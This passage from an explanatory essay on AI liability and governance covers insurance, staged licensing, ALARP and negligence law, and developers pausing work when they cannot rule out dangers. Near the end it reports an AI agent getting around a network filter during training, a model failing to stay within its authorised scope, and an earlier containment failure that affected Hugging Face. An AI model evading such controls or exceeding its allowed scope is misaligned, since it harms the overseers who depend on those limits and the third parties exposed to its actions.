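Compulsory insurance would make more money available for victims, and an insurer might charge less for a well-tested model. American nuclear law shows the limits of this approach. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance available to the industry. The Act helps victims get paid quickly, but it doesn't limit the damage, so victims or taxpayers bear any loss above the cap.

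An insurer also needs to know what to insure against. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple insurance model in which total losses depend on how often harmful events happen and how much each one costs. If events that cost $2 billion on average happen once in 50 years, the expected loss is $40 million a year. But if the insurer has overlooked a $1 trillion event with a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the true expected loss is $140 million a year. According to the paper, the main difficulty with AI is that nobody can list all the events an insurer would need to assign probabilities to.

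Under one proposal, one group would regularly write detailed disaster scenarios and another, working independently, would estimate their probabilities and losses. American terrorism insurers already do part of this. In one government exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta, in a scenario that specified the street corner and the wind direction. Such exercises would make AI insurance less arbitrary, but the probabilities would still be judgements. One flaw in a widely used model could also harm thousands of companies at once, and an insurer that covered many of them might not be able to pay.

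A provisional licence would legally require a staged release, with use limited until the developer resolves the remaining doubts. The approval scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), based mainly on aircraft certification, has some of the necessary parts. Under it, a developer would get a document that sets legal conditions for the model's use, along with instructions for keeping it safe after release. If the network model had only a twentieth of its planned users, the expected loss and gain might both fall in proportion, which would reduce the expected net cost from $40 million to $2 million. That may be a reasonable price for the information gained. But some losses don't shrink with the number of users, because a single thief could copy the weights and a single customer could start an epidemic.

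The public could also pay for tests, as British taxpayers already do through AISI. This helps small developers and gives the testers some independence, but taxpayers would be subsidising a private product. Fees like those the FDA charges would move the cost back to the companies. In either case, the money pays only for evidence, and someone else would still have to bear the loss if the tests missed something. If the possible losses are very large, society may need more certainty than any amount of testing can provide.

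British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The full-network test would cost $15 million, including the delay, and reduce the expected loss from $100 million to $20 million, so the developer would have to run it. American negligence law weighs costs similarly. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found a breach of duty, although such receivers were not yet common, because one would have cost little compared with the cargo lost. An AI developer might therefore be negligent for skipping a cheap test even if its competitors skip it too.

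ALARP is useful for choosing precautions, but it depends on estimates of q and L. If L is enormous, almost any expense looks proportionate, unless the developer argues that q is tiny. Taking every reasonable precaution may also leave a risk that is still too high. British regulators therefore set a limit above which they won't normally tolerate a risk, whatever the cost of reducing it. An AI regulator would need a similar limit, and some way to tell whether the risk from a developer's system was below it.

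### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Some developers already treat uncertainty about a model's dangers as a reason to add protection. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and safeguards than its earlier models. It hadn't established that the model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. Anthropic paid for the extra protection, and some customers probably had legitimate scientific questions refused by mistake. The public still bore the risk that the safeguards would fail.

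OpenAI applied a similar rule in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra models had reached its Critical level for hacking. It paused training for two weeks, held its largest planned run until 28 August, and stopped internal work that didn't meet stricter controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also introduced monitoring that adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed for the monitored work. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, OpenAI stops the process.

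OpenAI paid for the computation and bore the delay. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the monitoring costs directly to customers, although eWeek expects customers to wait longer for new models. Hugging Face had borne the consequences of OpenAI's earlier containment failure.

In September, after an agent got around a network filter during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This case was less uncertain because the tests had shown a failure. OpenAI gave up the revenue it expected from the model, and customers went without whatever improvements it would have brought.

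Anthropic, by contrast, has weakened its commitment to pause. *Affirmative safety* records the company's 2023 promise not to develop models at the next danger level until its security could probably stop criminals from stealing the weights. In February 2026, a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge would have made the company bear the uncertainty through lost sales and a weaker position, but the new policy leaves more of the risk with the public when the race is close.

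A pause by one company achieves less if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. If the rival is two months behind, the pause may prevent only two months of harm, while the company that stopped could lose its customers permanently. But every developer can make this argument, so they may all continue even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. A legal duty to pause could solve this problem among the companies it covers, but not with competitors in countries without such a law.
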